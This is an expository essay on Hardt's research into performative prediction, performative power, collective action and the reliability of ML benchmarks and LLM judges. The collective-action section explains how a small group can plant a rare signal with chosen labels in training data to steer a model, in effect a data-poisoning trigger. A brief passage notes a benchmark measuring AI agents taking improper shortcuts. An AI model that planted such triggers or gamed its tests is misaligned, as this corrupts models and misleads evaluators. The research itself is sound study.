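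*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites the Wisconsin study as evidence that outcomes jump at a cut-off. The effect in that study might be zero, so it is weak support, but the paper's theorem doesn't depend on it. Farina and Perdomo dropped every assumption about how people respond and let the institution choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced.

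In the clinic, the mixture could predict 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half. Half of the patients then get treatment and the other half fall ill. On the combined data, the best single prediction is 0.5, with an average loss of 0.25. The mixture's loss is only about 0.005 higher, so the clinic has almost nothing to gain by changing its model.

Farina and Perdomo proved that any no-regret algorithm finds such a mixture. A no-regret algorithm updates a model as data arrive, and its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The institution keeps every model the algorithm produces and picks one at random, with equal probability for each. Using a mixture also avoids a computational obstacle. Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues had shown that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, which makes a generally efficient method unlikely.

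The drawback is that the institution has to try out many models on real people. In September 2026, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, by Farina and Perdomo, reduced the number from a power of 1/δ to roughly d log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is how far from perfectly stable the mixture may be. The paper also showed that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixtures its method finds gives a single stable model. Perdomo co-wrote both papers, so they are partly the group's own work.

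### Learning, steering and power

The clinic's mixture is stable, but half of its patients fall ill under it. Predicting 0.5 for everyone would get them all treated. Stability means only that the institution has no reason to change its model, so people may still be badly off. The group later studied the institution's influence itself.

A firm can lower its performative risk in two ways. It can learn by fitting the current data better, or steer by influencing people so that the data change in its favour. In the coin example, the firm steers when it switches from the stable model to the optimal one. The switch raises the risk on the current data from 0.1875 to 0.1944, but it also changes the coin, which lowers the risk by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

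Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed measuring how much a firm can steer:

P = the largest value, over actions f open to the firm, of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is participant u's data now, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference between them. For a video platform, z could be the hours a viewer spends on one kind of video, or the length of the videos a creator makes. An investigator who measures the effect of any single action has a lower bound on P, because P is the largest effect over all the actions considered.

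If P is small, a firm can gain little by steering and might as well learn from its data. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a company that has to accept the market price. In a simple model based on strategic classification, they found that a monopoly has the most power, because people will spend up to the full value of its service to meet its algorithm's criteria. Personalised decisions increase that power and outside options reduce it. Two firms with interchangeable services can have no power, which mirrors Joseph Bertrand's nineteenth-century result that two sellers of identical goods are enough to remove profits.

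P appeals to competition regulators because they can measure it without first deciding which market a platform is in, a step that has complicated many cases. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tested this on web search in *An engine not a camera*, which takes its title from MacKenzie's book on financial models. Gabriele Carovano works at the Italian competition authority. The paper starts from a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for demoting rival shopping services in Google's search results while displaying its own prominently.

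They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results over five months. The extension could swap two results or hide advertisements and shopping boxes, and it recorded the position of each click without storing the searches. The cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

Google's top result received 43% of clicks when it stayed in place and 24% when it was moved down one place, a loss of 44%. It lost more than half its clicks when it was moved down two places, which is close to what the Commission had reported for Britain. The extension could only hide items, so the researchers estimated the effect of adding them by comparing pages with and without them. For searches that normally showed a shopping box, which made up only 3.2% of the data, the combination of advertisements, boxes and a drop of one place reduced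 the top result's clicks by 66%.

This is much stronger evidence than the credit simulation, because real people responded to changes that the researchers assigned at random. But the researchers recruited the participants personally, and they measured clicks rather than purchases or profits. A platform can also have this power without abusing it, since any useful ranking directs people's attention. Google's top result attracted more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there, which suggests that Google's own order was better than the alternatives.

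Whichever result the extension put first still got the most clicks on average. If a search engine's ranking were evaluated only by clicks, the data would support each of these orders, so each was close to performatively stable.

### What users can do together

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023) studies the reverse question of how far users can steer a platform. In the simplest strategy, a group agrees on a signal that hardly affects its members, such as a hidden watermark in their images or a small change in how they write. Members add the signal to their data and attach the label they want the platform to learn. If the strategy works, the model later gives that label to anyone who uses the signal.

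Let α be the group's share of the data and ξ the share of everybody else's data that would carry the signal by chance. If the platform learns the best possible model from the combined data, the strategy's success rate S(α) satisfies:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ

If 1% of users take part and their signal appears in one in 1,000 other records, the guaranteed success rate is 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90%. If the signal appears in one in 100, the guarantee falls to 1%. The signal's rarity matters more than the group's size, because the model learns what the signal means from the few records that contain it.

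The paper tested such strategies in more than 2,000 training runs of a language model that identified skills from freelancers' résumés, and found that very small groups could gain substantial control over its predictions. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out in their 2025 survey, control over predictions does not necessarily bring better pay or conditions. Gig workers, whose situation partly motivated the research, could raise their pay this way only if the platform's predictions affected it.

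### Uptake and criticism

Independent researchers have also studied performative prediction. Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and Lin Xiao extended the convergence results to a wide range of learning algorithms, and others studied cases where the data depend on earlier models or on several competing firms. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), covers 84 works selected from 724 search results. A survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues uses the group's definitions of stability and optimality, and sorts problems by how much an institution knows about the distribution map. For example, an institution that could accurately simulate people's responses could do all its retraining before deploying a model.

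Fybish and Susnjak pay more attention to harm. In one of their main examples, a hospital model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The outcome agrees with the prediction, so retraining would give the hospital no reason to change the model.

Cases like this support a criticism that De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) make in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, drawing on fifteen years of applied work with governments. They accept the 2020 paper's account of how predictions change data, but object that the research treats this as a technical problem to solve. They argue that all applied machine learning is performative, and that the right response is "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". In their view, an institution should judge a model by whether its effects are better than those of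 current practice, and the people affected should help decide what counts as better.

The criticism is fair to the work on retraining, including its latest extensions, because a theorem about stability doesn't show whether a hospital's patients are better off. It is less fair to the rest of the research. Performative power doesn't require an equilibrium, and the search experiment measured the effects of particular choices that a regulator could challenge. Collective action lets users influence a model without waiting for its owner to consult them, and the Wisconsin study examined whether a system already in use had helped students graduate. De Unánue and Sobrino are right that which effects are desirable is a political question, which this research doesn't settle, but the people deciding it need to know how large the effects are.

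## How models are tested and what the scores mean

People usually choose between models by comparing their scores on a benchmark, a shared task with test data and a scoring method. Since at least 2015, Hardt has studied how reliable these comparisons are, first with statisticians and theorists, then with his Berkeley students, and now with students in Tübingen.

### Why old test sets kept working

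In the 2010s, computer-vision researchers competed to classify photographs in a dataset called ImageNet. They chose between models using the same 50,000 test images year after year, which should have made the scores unreliable. If someone picks k models without looking at the n test items, the largest error in any score grows only like √(log k / n). If they use each score to decide what to try next, the error can grow like √(k/n). For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, ignoring constants, these errors are about 1 and 14 percentage points. A researcher could reach the larger error by submitting random guesses, keeping those that scored above average, and combining them by majority vote. The combination would score well on the test images but do no better than chance on new ones.

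In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, by following the original procedures. Models scored lower on the new sets, but those that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. If repeated use had made the old test sets unreliable, the newest models should have lost their lead, because their designers had had the most time to adapt to those sets.

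*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), which Hardt and Recht co-authored, offers an explanation based on similarity between models. If the test images happen to be a little too easy, one model's score will be too high, and the score of a second model that makes nearly the same mistakes will be too high by nearly the same amount. Testing the second model therefore adds little risk that one of the scores is badly wrong.

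Hardt and his collaborators compared 66 ImageNet models and counted how often two models were both right or both wrong about an image. This happened for 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right about 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong about 4.7%. By the standard calculation, researchers could test 257,397 models on the 50,000 images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking the models' similarity into account raised that number about fourfold.

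Both numbers assume that researchers fix the list of models in advance, which they don't. Mania and colleagues also proved a result for models chosen in response to earlier scores, but it requires all the models a researcher might have tried to be similar, including those never built. They came closest to testing this with an automatic search for good designs on CIFAR-10, which used earlier results to decide what to try. Its 20 best designs agreed on 97.6% of images, enough to allow 12 times as many tests as the standard calculation does. They regarded similarity as one part of the explanation. Hardt and Avrim Blum had proposed another, that researchers mostly react only when a model beats the record, and Hardt and Zrnic had proposed a third, that researchers gradually forget old results.

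In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but scores don't, so he regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. His department's most striking evidence is ImageNot, a dataset made to differ from ImageNet in everything except its size and number of classes. According to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, well-known image models trained from scratch on ImageNot ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Later papers adapted its title, including *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The latter showed that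 noisy data can reverse the correlation.

A benchmark can rank models correctly even with a good deal of error in its labels. If a yes-or-no test has wrong labels for a random 10% of its items, a model whose true accuracy is 90% will score 82%, and one whose true accuracy is 80% will score 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first. Hardt's department proved that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label for each item and spend the rest of the budget on more items.

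### The same preparation for every model

Every team on ImageNet trained on the same images, but companies train language models on different collections of text, many of them secret. Some of that text resembles the tests, and *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls using it "training on the test task". This differs from training on the test questions themselves, which is widely considered wrong. For example, a developer might include practice questions in the same format, or choose the mixture of training text that gives the highest benchmark scores.

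They evaluated 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after it, when developers had begun to report such practices. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and 19 points higher on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Then they gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems. They did the same for ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), which they had rewritten as multiple choice.

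| Test | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after the same preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

ARC and HellaSwag usually don't show the model the answer options. The evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. With this scoring, the gaps between newer and older models were about a point or less on both tests, and the gap on MMLU also fell to under a point. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have kept their lead in either format, so it seems they had mostly become better at multiple choice.

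A further experiment supports this explanation. Using only the older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave one copy of each the extra training. The trained copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, much like the newer models. The difference disappeared when both sets of copies then received the same training.

The adjustment also makes the field's progress look slower. With it, newer models raised the best score achievable with a given amount of computation by only about a sixth as much on MMLU and a fifth as much on GSM8K. Some of the sudden jumps in ability that researchers call emergence became less mysterious too. Without preparation, older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. After 64,000 practice examples, models trained with roughly a twentieth of that computation did better than guessing.

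Newer models could still be better to use, because the comparison holds training computation fixed and many of them were small models trained on far more text. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run. The paper doesn't propose banning the practice. It draws a comparison with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, held at an altitude of 2,340 metres, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers responded by letting everyone train that way.

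In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026, first posted in 2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt turned the adjustment into a general procedure. They trained each of 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on each of 24 benchmarks' own training data and ranked the resulting 1,464 models. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With this training, the average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the share of pairs in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Among the mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

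The extra training might itself make the models alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models, before that training, predicted ordinary text published in 2025, after all the models had been released. For models not tuned to follow instructions, the ranking by this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the extra training (τ = 0.78), so the training seems to reveal a difference that was already there. For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was weaker (τ = 0.51).

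Two features of the study make agreement easier to reach. The largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and large models tend to beat small ones at everything after the extra training. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which this training didn't work as intended, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The method can also be hard to apply, since many new benchmarks come without training data and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a guide for people who plan to adapt a model, and recommend ordinary testing for those who will use one as it is.

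Stable rankings matter more when developers combine many tests into one table. Suppose model A beats model B on one test and B beats A on another, so their average ranks are equal. Adding a weak third model that finishes between A and B on the first test and last on the second pushes B down a place on the first test, which puts A ahead overall. Zhang and Hardt had earlier used voting theory to show that the more the tests in such a table differ, the more sensitive the table is to such irrelevant changes.

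### Models as judges

Many tests of language models have no answer key, so a person would otherwise have to judge each answer. Developers save money by using another model as the judge. Model judges make systematic mistakes, including a bias towards their own answers, and collecting more of their judgments doesn't correct these mistakes.

Prediction-powered inference can correct for this. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates, Clara Fannjiang, Jordan and Zrnic introduced it in 2023. In its simplest form, it adds together two averages:

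estimate = average of f(x) over N unlabelled items + average of (y − f(x)) over n labelled items

Suppose a model acting as a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People check another 200 and find that the judge's pass rate on those is 5 points too high. The estimate of the true pass rate is then 80 − 5 = 75%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the 200 answers are drawn at random from the same population as the 10,000.

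A good judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose people and the judge grade the same 200 answers, and the judge passes 15 that people failed and fails 5 that people passed. The 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points, compared with 6 points using the human labels alone. Without the judge, researchers would need about 370 human labels to get the same margin. Survey statisticians have long known this correction as the difference estimator. The 2023 paper extended it to many other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and gave confidence intervals that are valid whichever model makes the predictions.

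Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Hardt then found that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. Researchers who would have needed 200 labels without a judge will still need at least 100.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 times in 100. At best, the judge flags all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones, so half of its flags are mistaken. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best correction reduces the number of human labels needed by the fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 100 human labels give the same precision as 180 would without the judge. If the model and the judge are both 99% accurate, 100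 labels are equivalent to 198, and this number approaches 200 without reaching it as both accuracies rise together toward 100%.

The limit doesn't apply to judges that are clearly better than the model. If a judge is right 99% of the time about a model that is right 75% of the time, and errs equally often in each direction, one human label can be as useful as about 19 would be without the judge. Grading can be easier than answering, so a judge that couldn't have solved a problem may still grade it accurately enough for the limit not to apply. But developers most need help testing their newest models, for which better judges are hardest to find.

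*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), by independent researchers, instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the example above, the judge passes about 97% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so if it passes 80% overall, the true pass rate must be 75%. According to the paper, most existing systems still treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or use rules of thumb to correct them.

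### Clicks and what people value

Even a perfectly estimated score may measure the wrong thing. Social media companies face this problem when they rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks and replies. A person may click on a post because it is useful or because it is infuriating. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treated the value of a post to its reader as a hidden quantity that must be inferred from behaviour, much as psychologists treat intelligence or anxiety. They ran their model on millions of users at Twitter, where Belli worked.

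The method depends on an action whose meaning is fairly clear. For Twitter, Milli and colleagues used the button that lets readers ask to see a kind of post less often. Few people press it, but it can be used to estimate what more common actions mean. Suppose readers press the button on 1% of the posts they don't value and never on those they do. If they press it on 0.2% of the posts they reply to, then they don't value about a fifth of the posts they reply to. This assumes that replying to a post they don't value doesn't itself make them more or less likely to press the button. The designer still has to decide what "value" should mean, and Milli and colleagues argued that this choice should be explicit. They then used qualitative methods to check whether the model's results matched the intended meaning.

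Milli later led an audit of Twitter's ranking, with Dragan but without Hardt, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected about ten posts from the top of their personalised timeline and about ten of the latest posts from accounts they followed. They answered questions about each post. Of the political posts in the personalised timeline, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the political posts chosen by the algorithm made them feel worse about the other side.

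Overall, users slightly preferred the posts that the algorithm chose, but not the political ones. When the researchers reordered the posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. That ranking might also have strengthened echo chambers, because people tended not to want posts from their opponents. Stated preferences are therefore not a neutral measure of value either. The audit covers one platform over a few weeks, but it compared two sets of posts for the same people, so differences between users can't explain the result.

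### The book and the question of validity

Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), which expands the essay of the same name, brings together the work on test sets and rankings. Hardt put a version online in 2025, and Princeton University Press published the book on 6 October 2026. Ten days later, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presented Hardt as someone who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they are badly broken but repairable.

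Other researchers have begun to cite this work, though not always to use its methods. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often AI agents take improper shortcuts, cites the book for an overview of how test data leak into training. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites the paper on training on the test task. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) take from the book the idea that competition on benchmarks is the "iron rule" of machine learning, but they ask a question that researchers can't answer with stable rankings.

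Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether a test measures the ability that people say it measures, which psychologists call construct validity. A score shows how well a model does on one dataset and one precisely defined problem. They argue that researchers need further assumptions, and evidence for them, to conclude anything more. Raji, Bender and colleagues had already argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2022) that no finite set of tasks can stand for general ability. They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers define what they want to measure and justify the claim that they have measured it. Truong and Koyejo's Stanford textbook, *AI Measurement Science* (2026), also starts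 from validity.

In his essay, Hardt accepts all the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they give a distorted picture of what models can do. But he argues that benchmarks have driven progress by ranking models, and that a ranking can be right even when the scores mean little. Zhang and colleagues argue against simply picking a benchmark close to one's own use, because benchmarks that are supposed to test the same skill often disagree, none matches a real application exactly, and users often adapt a model before they use it. A ranking that holds across many tests is more likely to hold for a use that nobody has tested.

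This is a good answer for someone choosing a model to adapt, but agreement between tests doesn't show what they measure. If a school ranked all its pupils from age 5 to 15 on spelling, arithmetic and running, the three rankings would largely agree because older children are better at all three, even though the spelling test doesn't measure running. Similarly, the main factor behind Zhang and colleagues' rankings rises with the amount of computation used in training.

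Freiesleben and Zezulka set two conditions for treating ImageNet as a sign of progress in image classification. The dataset must represent the task properly, and its results must hold on other versions of the task. ImageNot provides strong evidence for the second condition but little evidence about the first. Freiesleben and Zezulka require more of a benchmark that a government uses to choose a weather model, because its scores must also reflect what happens when people act on the forecasts. A model could have the lowest average error and still miss the few storms for which people need a warning.
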